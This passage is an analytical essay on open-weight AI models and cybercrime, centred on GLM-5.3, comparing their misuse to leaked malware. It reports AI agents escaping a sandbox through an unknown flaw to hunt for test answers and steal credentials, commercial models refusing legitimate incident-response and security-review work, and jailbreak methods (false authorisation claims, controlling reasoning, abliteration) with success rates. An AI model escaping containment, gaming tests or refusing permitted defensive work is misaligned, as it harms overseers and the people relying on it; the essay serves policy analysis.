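These add-ons resemble malware derivatives more than uncensored text models do. Removing a text model's refusals usually gives the user access to what the model could already produce, while a LoRA of a private person gives an image model a new capability, though one that takes little skill to add. The LoRA is more like an XWorm plugin than a fork, because the base model stays unchanged and one user can collect many add-ons.

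The purpose of the add-ons is also more obvious. Nearly a third of the Flux models in the study depicted real people, while less than 4% of the uncensored text models that Lin and colleagues later identified on Hugging Face had descriptions that mentioned offensive hacking. The two collections are not directly comparable, but the text collection included only models without safeguards, so the gap would probably be wider if both studies had counted every modified model.

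An uncensored chatbot helps with only part of a ransomware attack, but someone who wants to make a fake sexual image of a classmate needs little besides an image model and photographs, which are often online, and can do everything at home. People can therefore misuse a model within minutes of modifying it, so the number of modified models is a better indicator of harm for this kind of abuse than for hacking. It still doesn't show how many victims there are, because one model can produce any number of images and some downloads lead to none.

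Open weights have also mattered more here because closed image models commonly filter what they produce. But a closed model can cause the same harm if its owner allows it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of Grok. In early 2026, people used its image generator on the social network X to make sexualised images of real people, without having to download or modify anything.

Websites can limit the supply of modified models when they try. Civitai told a child-protection organisation that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site for making realistic images of actual children. Adults had less protection until May 2025, when Civitai banned all models of real people. The news site 404 Media reported that by July users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

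## GLM-5.3: a release that tests the prediction

Uncensored text models seem to have added little to hacking so far, but much of the evidence comes from models that were not very good at hacking. GLM-5.3, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published at the end of August 2026, is a harder test because it can turn a software flaw into a working exploit with very little human help. If its misuse follows the pattern of leaked malware source code, modified copies should have appeared within days, the first harmful use within days or weeks, and maintained criminal products some months later.

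### From GLM-5.2 to the first modified copies

Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released the previous version, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers worried GLM-5.2 would make advanced hacking cheaper, since it cost roughly half as much to run as the closed models it rivalled.

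Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai credited all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That training included practice on hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The original developer therefore improved the model's capabilities in about two months without building a new base model.

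Other people could download GLM-5.2 and attempt the same training, though it would take far more computing power and expertise than removing refusals. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that such training could make an open-weight model more useful to attackers than a closed one.

Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, as reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence lets anyone modify the model and sell the result.

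*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days. That speed is to be expected now that Heretic and similar tools exist, and the first copies of Mirai appeared about as quickly. The full model needs data-centre hardware, so most people who want to use a modified version have to rent computers.

Some versions were advertised for use in attacks. Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face removed one of these in early October. Like Ice IX's advertising, a menacing name is weak evidence that a version is more capable than the original.

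### How many months behind the open models are

Evaluators usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the closed model whose performance is closest to the open model's, then count the time between the two releases.

AISI based its estimate of 4 to 7 months on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with little security knowledge and others for an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier.

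The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so the models might not get as far against a well-protected company.

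AISI also estimated that a long attempt at the network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives an estimate for GLM-5.3 from the research group Epoch AI, which combines several hacking tests into one index. CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September.

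| Evaluator | Open model | Performed like | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Leading US models of about April 2026 | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Leading closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

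Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the leading models of that month, while Epoch AI estimated that it was still at the level of the models that came before Mythos. The disagreement matters because anyone who treats GLM-5.3 as a test of what would have happened if Mythos had leaked is relying on CAISI's estimate.

The gap also reflects what the models can do, without accounting for which ones criminals can use. In its July tests, CAISI switched off the filters and monitoring around the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. For a criminal who can't get past those restrictions, GLM-5.3 may be the best model available for writing exploits, even if it is half a year behind.

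### Anthropic's exploit tests

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. It has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are dangerous, because it sells closed models that compete with the cheaper GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model significantly increases the hacking capabilities available to malicious people, but that defenders can benefit too.

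Their main test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. In a second test, with 100 tasks in other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero.

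CAISI's September results on ExploitBench look quite different, with GLM-5.3 scoring 61.1% and the best American model 100%. Vonk explains that CAISI gave partial credit and counted the best of three attempts, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. The comparison models probably differed too, because Anthropic used its own model from April and CAISI used the best American result it had. GLM-5.3 could therefore be close to Mythos Preview and well behind the leading models of September. On ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing, CAISI reported 9.4% for GLM-5.3 and 44.4% for the best American model.

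CAISI nevertheless called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". Japan's AI Safety Institute rated it more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

The trials on real browsers are more convincing than the percentages. An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another trial, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

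Epoch AI's staff, who don't sell a competing model, produced a similar attack on Firefox with GLM-5.3, according to Lambert. So Anthropic's commercial interest isn't a reason to dismiss the main finding.

### Safeguards that users could avoid or remove

Fasano and colleagues tried three ways to get GLM-5.3 to carry out an attack it should have refused, making 50 attempts with each in a simulated setting. The model complied 64% of the time when they said it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and 92% of the time when they controlled how its reasoning began. An abliterated version complied every time.

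The abliteration cost about $4,400 in computing, and the team estimated that people who had done it before would need only about $1,200. That is several times the cost of undoing Llama 2's safety training, but far less than a typical ransom demand from a well-known gang. Only one person has to pay, because everyone else can download the modified model. It refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions.

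The team could try only the cover story on Claude, because Anthropic's customers don't have the weights and can't control how the model's reasoning begins. Claude refused it in the test. But in the criminals' logs that Biasini collected, similar claims of permission usually worked on commercial coding programs, including ones made by American companies. The simulated test may therefore make closed models look safer than they are in use.

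Anthropic described GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards", even though Z.ai had spent two weeks working on safeguards. Vonk thinks both accounts can be true, because users could remove whatever Z.ai had added. He also notes that Anthropic ended its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, a request that could be both sincere and convenient for a competitor.

Users may not need to remove a model's refusals to write exploits with it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same skills without a stated criminal purpose. A hacker could therefore use the model right after downloading it, as criminals did with LockBit's builder, so the number of uncensored copies is a poor guide to how much hacking people do with a model.

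### Irregular's simulated attacks

The AI security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could perform the parts of an attack other than building an exploit, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

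*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes what the model did in those three. It started from one application it had broken into, reached services inside the network, coordinated work on several machines and repaired its own scripts when they broke. It did not refuse any of the 13 tasks, although Irregular used the official version, not an uncensored one. Success "at least once" is a generous standard, though, because an attacker who gets one chance before the victim notices would need a more reliable model.

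Irregular also found a reason to distrust some test scores. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had used code it remembered from its training, which could help it notice what had changed. It repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when the researchers told it not to. Closed models also rely on memory, so this reliance affects comparisons between models less than it affects estimates of how well any of them would do on a company's private software. Memory can't fully explain the discovery of the browser flaws that nobody had reported before.

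### Lambert's argument of 6 October

The tests establish that GLM-5.3 could help criminals, but on 6 October Nathan Lambert argued that there was little sign that it had. He wrote that Mythos had been introduced in April as something close to a cyber weapon and that GLM-5.3 had since matched its capability, yet little had publicly changed more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. He concluded that people who had predicted unprecedented harm from current open models were "set up to be wrong". Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, summarises the essay as arguing that the case for banning open models is weaker because no serious attacks have been publicly attributed to the model.

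The second step of the argument holds on Anthropic's figures and roughly on CAISI's, but less well on Epoch AI's. The third step depends on how long harm should take to appear. Less than six weeks had passed since GLM-5.3's release. That was long enough for a fast attack like WannaCry, which came four weeks after the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, but too short for one like Carbanak, whose operators needed months inside each bank.

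There are also reasons to think Lambert was right about the size of the effect. Saxe points out that skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into any organisation they choose, so a model that is better at writing exploits helps them less than its test scores suggest. He adds that AI has been good at deceiving people for several years without completely changing how attackers operate.

### The flaws disclosed in October

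Later that month, software makers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". The most prominent was PHP2Shell, a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. By 25 October, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand were asking in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) whether they had been wrong about open-weight models.

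The known facts about PHP2Shell do not point to GLM-5.3. *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that security researchers found the flaws during audits with OpenAI and Google models. They told PHP's developers, who published emergency fixes on 21 October. It is unclear which models, if any, were involved in a critical GitLab flaw disclosed around the same time, or in the suspected theft of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Lambert considers cryptocurrency a poor indicator anyway, because thieves robbed exchanges long before they had capable AI models.

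A wave of disclosures also doesn't necessarily mean a rise in attacks, because people disclose flaws so that others can fix them. SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks.

Open-weight models could still matter after a flaw is patched. Once a patch is public, an attacker can study it to work out the flaw and then attack people who haven't installed it. ExploitBench tests almost exactly this, because it gives the model both the vulnerable program and the patch. Criminals could therefore use GLM-5.3 to exploit flaws that researchers found with closed models, before everyone updates. No public evidence shows that this happened with PHP2Shell, but each flaw that researchers disclose gives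 criminals another opportunity to try it.

Lambert revisited his argument on 30 October and largely stood by it, but he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had described a new period of instability. He still distinguished between public infrastructure failing and technology companies having to work much harder to protect their customers. He said the disruption had so far mostly affected people running large digital services, but accepted that this could change.

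Lambert and his critics are therefore partly arguing about what counts as a disaster. Anyone who predicted many more urgent patches was right, but essential services had not collapsed by the end of October.

### Why investigators can rarely name the model

Lambert's evidence is that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, but one could have happened without being publicly linked to the model. No AI company sees what people ask a privately run model, and victims can rarely tell from their logs which model, if any, the attacker used.

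Lin, Liao and colleagues identified the models behind some criminal chatbots by the style of their answers, but they could question those chatbots as much as they liked. An investigator who has only a victim's logs can't do that. Fine-tuning can also change a model's style, and attackers often edit its output.

Reports of attacks can also use "AI" to mean either a model or the agent software that runs it. In August, before GLM-5.3's weights were public, the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. As with OpenCode, the fact that the agents were open source doesn't show whether the model behind them was open or closed.

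GLM-5.3 is so large that most criminals would have to rent computers or pay a company that already runs it, as the INC and Gentlemen affiliates paid OpenRouter for access to models. This makes it somewhat less private than a small model, because those companies have payment records and some can see the requests. But a company that rents out bare machines normally can't see what its customers type into a model, and any company needs a reason to look.

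The public record therefore likely overstates the share of misuse that involves closed models. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites two cases of hackers using AI agents to carry out much of an attack, and both came from Anthropic's reports on misuse of its own models. Saxe expects attackers to avoid relying heavily on closed models because the companies monitor how their models are used. Some attackers seem less cautious, such as the ransomware affiliates who reworded their requests.

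Saxe also argues that most criminal businesses are not held back by any single task and would benefit from help with many. If he is right, the harm from GLM-5.3 would mainly be more attacks or faster ones, and no single incident would have required the model. Even a clear rise in total attacks would be difficult to attribute to GLM-5.3, because Kimi K3, another Chinese model that CAISI tested on ExploitBench, was due to have its weights published at the end of July, and closed models were improving at the same time.

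Better evidence may come late, from a seized computer, an exposed server or a court case. Kaspersky exposed Carbanak about 18 months after the date of its first samples, and Mirai's creators pleaded guilty nearly 15 months after Jha published the code. If criminals were using GLM-5.3 in September 2026, proof could easily take until 2028 to become public.

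## Where the comparison fails

Malware and open-weight models differ in at least six ways that affect the prediction:

| Difference | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Malware exists to do harm, while a model has many uses | Less harm per copy, but more kinds of harm |
| A bot runs on almost any device, while a frontier model needs expensive hardware | Slower spread of private copies, for now |
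| Programmers can read and extend code, but not weights | Fewer capability upgrades by modifiers |
| Malware gains abilities from its modifiers, and models mainly from official releases | Shorter life for each derivative, but faster improvement overall |
| Malware leaves files on victims' machines, while a private model leaves only its output | More misuse that nobody reports, and later reports of the rest |
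| Malware developers hide, while most people who modify models work publicly and legally | Faster copying, but fewer criminal kits |

### Malware has one use and a model has many

Anyone who compiles leaked ransomware and runs it outside a laboratory is probably committing a crime, but most people who download an open-weight model want to write software, summarise documents or chat. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who campaigns for open models, compares a model to a hammer, because a manufacturer can do only so much to make a hammer safe, and whether it helps or harms depends more on the person using it. A thousand copies of a model should therefore lead to much less crime than a thousand copies of Mirai.

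Most users of an open-weight model are harmless, but the damage depends on the worst few. Ten ransomware gangs do as much damage with a model whether or not a million harmless people also use it. A general-purpose model can also help with crimes that leaked malware could not. Saxe expects criminals to use fine-tuned models to run long romance scams with very little human supervision. We cannot predict how fast that will happen from the history of Zeus and Mirai.

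### What a frontier model costs to run

Mirai ran on other people's security cameras, and the owners paid for the electricity. GLM-5.3 is too large to run on such devices. It uses only about 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, but the computer has to keep all of them in memory. The smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion per token.

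Unsloth, which publishes compressed models, lists the memory that each version needs in Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash* and in its guide to the full model:

| Bits per parameter | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 223 GB | 100 GB |
| 2 | 245 GB | 115 GB |
| 3 | 290–360 GB | 128–150 GB |
| 4 | 372–475 GB | 162–210 GB |
| 8 | 810 GB | 350 GB |

A typical home computer has 16 or 32 GB of memory. The 2-bit version of the full model fits on a high-end Apple desktop with 256 GB, but compression this heavy degrades a model's output. In Unsloth's tests, the smallest version of Flash matched the uncompressed model's next token 71% of the time, compared with 92% for the larger of the 4-bit versions. A different token is often harmless, but an agent attacking a network makes many thousands of choices in a row, so the smallest versions are probably worse at hacking than you would expect from the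 published scores.

A programmer who blogs as jyn estimates that the hardware to run Flash at home costs $5,000 to $15,000. One user got about 20 tokens a second, or 1.7 million a day, from a graphics card costing around $6,000. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated network attack. Much of that was probably text the model read, which takes less time than writing, but attacking a company with a single card would still be slow. Saxe estimated that GLM-5.2, which is the same size as GLM-5.3, would run on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre chips.

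Renting costs much less up front. The hosting company Featherless charges $1.40 per million tokens that GLM-5.3 reads and $4.40 per million that it writes. AISI paid $6.12 per task with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks that both models always solved. One attempt at the network attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although that model did not get as far as GLM-5.2. Any criminal can afford these prices, but a hosting company can keep records and close accounts. Saxe expects a black market to let criminals avoid these companies, with those who own hardware selling access to others, much as criminals already sell stolen passwords.

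*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the cost of running and fine-tuning the largest models concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. The safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, which made GLM-5.3, jointly produced the framework. One skilled team can modify a model so that others don't have to, but the others still need hardware to run it on.

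Hardware requirements therefore slow the spread of private copies, especially among the low-skill users who made most of the copies of Mirai. They do less to limit the number of victims, because one computer running a model can attack many networks, while a bot has to run on every device it controls. Hardware requirements are also falling quickly. According to Unsloth, Flash outperforms GLM-5.2, a model more than twice its size released about ten weeks earlier.

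### Nobody can edit weights line by line

A programmer who wanted Mirai to infect a new kind of router could find the part of the code that broke into devices, add an exploit and leave the rest alone. Nobody can edit weights this way. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have not yet established which training material produces which ability. Someone who wants to teach GLM-5.3 a new skill has to fine-tune it, then test whether it gained the skill and which others it lost. Most people who modify models will not do this work, so upgrades like those made to Mirai should be rarer.

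However, many of the improvements an attacker wants require no change to the weights. A model attacks a network through an agent program such as OpenCode, and agent programs are ordinary source code. A programmer can give the agent a new scanning tool or a working exploit, or give the model a description of a flaw that was not in its training data. Tse and colleagues similarly point out that when developers filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, a user can supply it later.

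The malware record may therefore be a better guide to how hacking agents will develop than to how modified models will. Forks of an agent program can accumulate functions the way forks of Mirai accumulated exploits, and their developers can switch each fork to a better model when one comes out.

Unreadable weights are also less of an obstacle once researchers have worked out how to make a particular change. For example, Heretic's users can abliterate a model without understanding its weights. A similar shortcut for adding hacking skill would make this difference matter much less, but there is no sign of one so far.

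### Models improve mainly through official releases

Leaked malware usually stops getting help from its original author, so any new abilities have to come from the people who modify it. The biggest improvement to GLM-5.2 came from Z.ai itself. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* lists the company's own test results for the two models, which share the same base model:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
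| CyberGym (finding and triggering flaws in source code) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, exploits completed with a two-hour limit | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, exploits completed with a six-hour limit | 39 | 130 |

Z.ai made these gains in about two months. The earlier studies of uncensored models found no comparable gains by outside modifiers, although they mostly measured refusals rather than skill. A criminal service built on an uncensored GLM-5.2 in June would have been outdated by September. ISFB's forks, by contrast, were still in use and under development about seven years after the leak.

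Outdated models stay useful for longer than exploits do. EternalBlue became less useful as people patched their computers. A model that can write an exploit from a patch can do the same with next year's patches, so it stays useful after people fix the flaws it has already exploited.

Criminals can also move easily to the next release, because removing refusals is cheap and quick. The week after Flash came out, jyn reported that a group called DealignAI had already published an abliterated version. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between what models will do with safeguards and what they can do without them grows with model size. If that continues, criminals will gain more from removing refusals with each new generation.

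Forecasters should therefore pay more attention to the dates of official open-weight releases than to the development of any one derivative. Because of these releases, models are expected to improve faster than malware did after the Cerberus leak, when Hook's remote control took 28 months to arrive. The improvement also depends on a few companies. If Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others stopped publishing the weights of their best models, people could go on using the old ones but would lose their largest source of upgrades. Malware doesn't depend on companies in this way, since no company's decision could have stopped people from developing Mirai.

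### A private model leaves no file behind

Researchers counted Mirai's variants and traced ransomware to Babuk by comparing files. An attack that uses a privately run model leaves behind the commands and programs the model produced, but no copy of the model itself to compare.

An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how little attack logs can reveal about the model behind an attack. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker's AI agents, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model was behind them, or even whether it was commercial or open-weight. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. If a criminal had been running a private model, nobody would have been in a position to make that announcement.

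Developers can hide a signature in a model's weights or in the text it produces, so that others can trace a derivative or its output. According to Tse and colleagues, people can defeat these methods with some effort. The methods are therefore more useful against careless users than against a gang.

Defenders can still detect an attack without knowing which model took part, because the attacker has to log in, move between computers and copy or encrypt files, and security software can watch for all of that. Hugging Face spotted its intrusion this way. The main loss is in attribution. The lag from a model's release to its first harmful use may therefore be as short as in the malware cases, but the lag to the first public report will be longer. A year without reported misuse is weaker evidence of safety for a model than for leaked malware.

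### Most modifiers have no reason to hide

Malware authors such as Jha use false names, but people who remove refusals from models can work in the open. They can cooperate more easily than criminals can, which helps explain why modified versions of a popular model now appear within days.

Legality also changes the packaging stage, because legitimate companies and volunteers already supply much of what Citadel's customers paid for, through programs such as Ollama and OpenCode and services such as OpenRouter, which ransomware affiliates have already used. Criminals therefore have less need of their own kits for models, and there may be fewer of them than we would expect from the malware record. A lack of kits would not mean that criminals weren't using the models.

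The public record is good evidence of what hobbyists are doing, but a gang that fine-tuned a model on data it had stolen would have no reason to upload the model. Counts of models on Hugging Face can therefore show how quickly uncensored models become available, but not what the most dangerous users have built.

People who modify models legally are also subject to rules that malware authors ignore. Tse and colleagues note that under the European Union's code of practice, someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks can become its "provider", with duties of their own. They also suggest that sites distributing models could check users' identities. jyn doubts that a ban on hosting Flash in the United States and Europe would achieve much, because the weights would reappear on file-sharing sites, though it might put off casual users.

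### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against an intruder

Defenders can also run open-weight models, and the best-known example is Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI had been running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, on the ExploitGym test. The models were supposed to have no access to the wider internet, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in a program called Artifactory and searched Hugging Face's datasets for the test's answers.

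The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of Hugging Face's computers run their code. From there they collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. Most of their actions failed, but they could try so many that the failures hardly mattered.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company first asked Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to work out from the log what the agents had done, but the models refused much of the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. With the model's help, staff reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials that the agents had touched and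 separated real damage from decoys in hours, when this would normally have taken days. Keeping the work in-house also meant that no stolen credentials went to another company.

Ng wrote that an open model had "helped save the day". That slightly overstates GLM-5.2's role, because Hugging Face describes the model analysing the log and does not say that the model detected or stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised having a capable model ready to run privately before an attack.

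Ng describes a similar experience in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused to complete a security review of OpenWorker, an agent program his team had written. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng says several security officers have complained to him about the same problem.

#### Weighing this against what attackers gain

Open weights give both attackers and defenders privacy and freedom from refusals. Freedom from refusals currently seems more useful to defenders. Criminals have often got commercial models to help by falsely claiming to have permission, but the models refused to help Hugging Face even though it had a genuine reason.

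This advantage may not last, because AI companies can remove it. Anthropic and OpenAI already give selected organisations access to their strongest models for finding and fixing flaws. If they gave verified defenders access with fewer restrictions, those defenders would need open weights less. Attackers would still benefit from a model that nobody monitors, which Saxe considers the more important gain for them.

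Defenders also have more to do after the model has finished. Z.ai reports that it and Chinese security teams used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity and the oldest dating from 1981. This work, done before the weights were public, could be a large benefit, but somebody has to write a fix for each flaw and install it on every affected computer. jyn argues that finding flaws has become easy while installing the fixes remains slow, particularly in power grids and other systems that operators can't easily switch off.

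The July incident is therefore good evidence that open weights can help a technology company with skilled staff and its own data-centre hardware, but much weaker evidence that they would help a hospital with too few staff to install updates. Organisations like that suffered badly from WannaCry. The incident also provides no evidence about how attackers use open weights, since OpenAI's models are closed.

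### The marginal-risk framework

Whether open weights do more harm than good depends partly on what people could have done without them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk and applied them to two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making fake sexual images of real people |
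|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, search for flaws automatically | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk | Attackers already had free tools for this | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Websites can remove images, but the software is everywhere |
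| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model | Many known cases, with models fine-tuned to depict particular people |
| 5. Consider how easily defences could adapt | Defenders can use the same models | Nobody can recall the image models, but sites can act against models of particular people |
| 6. State assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders will keep their better access to the best tools | People can share images on private or anonymous services |
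| **Marginal risk in early 2024** | **Low** | **Considerable** |

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Some had shown that an open model could do something harmful but did not consider whether a search engine or a closed model could do it too. Those studies were not necessarily wrong, but they could not establish an added risk on their own.

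The same reasoning explains why EternalBlue added far more risk than another renamed copy of Mirai.

Both of the 2024 verdicts have proved fairly accurate. Tens of thousands of models for making images of real people have since appeared, and uncensored text models seem to have added little to hacking. But the low estimate for hacking depended on defenders having better access to the best tools, and Hugging Face found in July 2026 that the best commercial models would not do the work it needed. The estimate also covered only finding flaws, and Kapoor and colleagues said that writing malware would need a separate analysis. They also acknowledged that their framework leaves out risks nobody has thought of and does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks.

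### Marginal risk grows with capability

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described broad agreement that people should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that of existing alternatives. The main objection is that each release becomes one of the existing alternatives for the next, so each developer in turn can truthfully say that its model adds little. If each of ten releases raised the expected harm by 5%, none would look alarming, but together they would raise it by 63%.

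Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call this a "slippery slope" and say that developers should not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) accepted part of this argument in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They judged the marginal risk of the release to be small but said that, because of the slippery slope, developers should also consider the absolute risk. They thought they might have underestimated what the model could do after harmful fine-tuning, partly because their training data included no examples of real, previously unknown flaws.

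The baseline can also move in the other direction. Tse and colleagues argue that the same model is less dangerous to a society with better defences, so a release that would be reckless one year might be acceptable two years later. But defences would have to improve faster than models, which is difficult given the speed of recent releases.

Recent progress in exploit writing has also come in large steps. In July 2026, American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. Some people took this as a sign that the alarm about open weights was exaggerated. GLM-5.3, whose weights were released at the end of August, built dozens of complete exploits in Anthropic's tests. Although the tests differed, a conclusion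 about open-weight models that was reasonable in July was out of date by September.

The estimate also depends on what a criminal would otherwise have used. Compared with a commercial model that he can jailbreak, GLM-5.3 mainly offers lower prices and no record of his requests. Compared with Kimi K3, it offers complete exploits. Compared with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, it offers an ability he could not otherwise get.

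## Making a forecast from the malware record

A checkable forecast needs an event outsiders can verify, a deadline and a probability. Security experts rarely gave all three after malware leaks, but some came close, and enough time has passed to score their forecasts about Carberp, ZeusVM and NukeBot.

| Leak | Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carberp source code, June 2013 | Over 30 variants, with a sharp rise within months | Right | Variants unproven, largest thefts not foreseen | Too early |
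| ZeusVM builder, June 2015 | A boom in botnets by the end of summer | Right | Probably too high | Right for the first botnets |
| NukeBot source code, March 2017 | Real thefts within months | Right | Not stated | Right for the first attacks, but the peak came in 2018 |

### Carberp: the worst derivative took 18 months to come to light

By mid-June 2013 several forums had links to the whole Carberp archive, and Krebs on Security (2013) reported that many experts feared new hybrids of banking malware. In American Banker's *Trojan Source Code Leak Could Lead to Explosion of New Malware*, Ken Baylor of the research company NSS Labs said that the Zeus leak had quickly produced 10 variants and that Carberp would bring at least three times as many. He expected a "major uptick in modified crimeware over the next few months".

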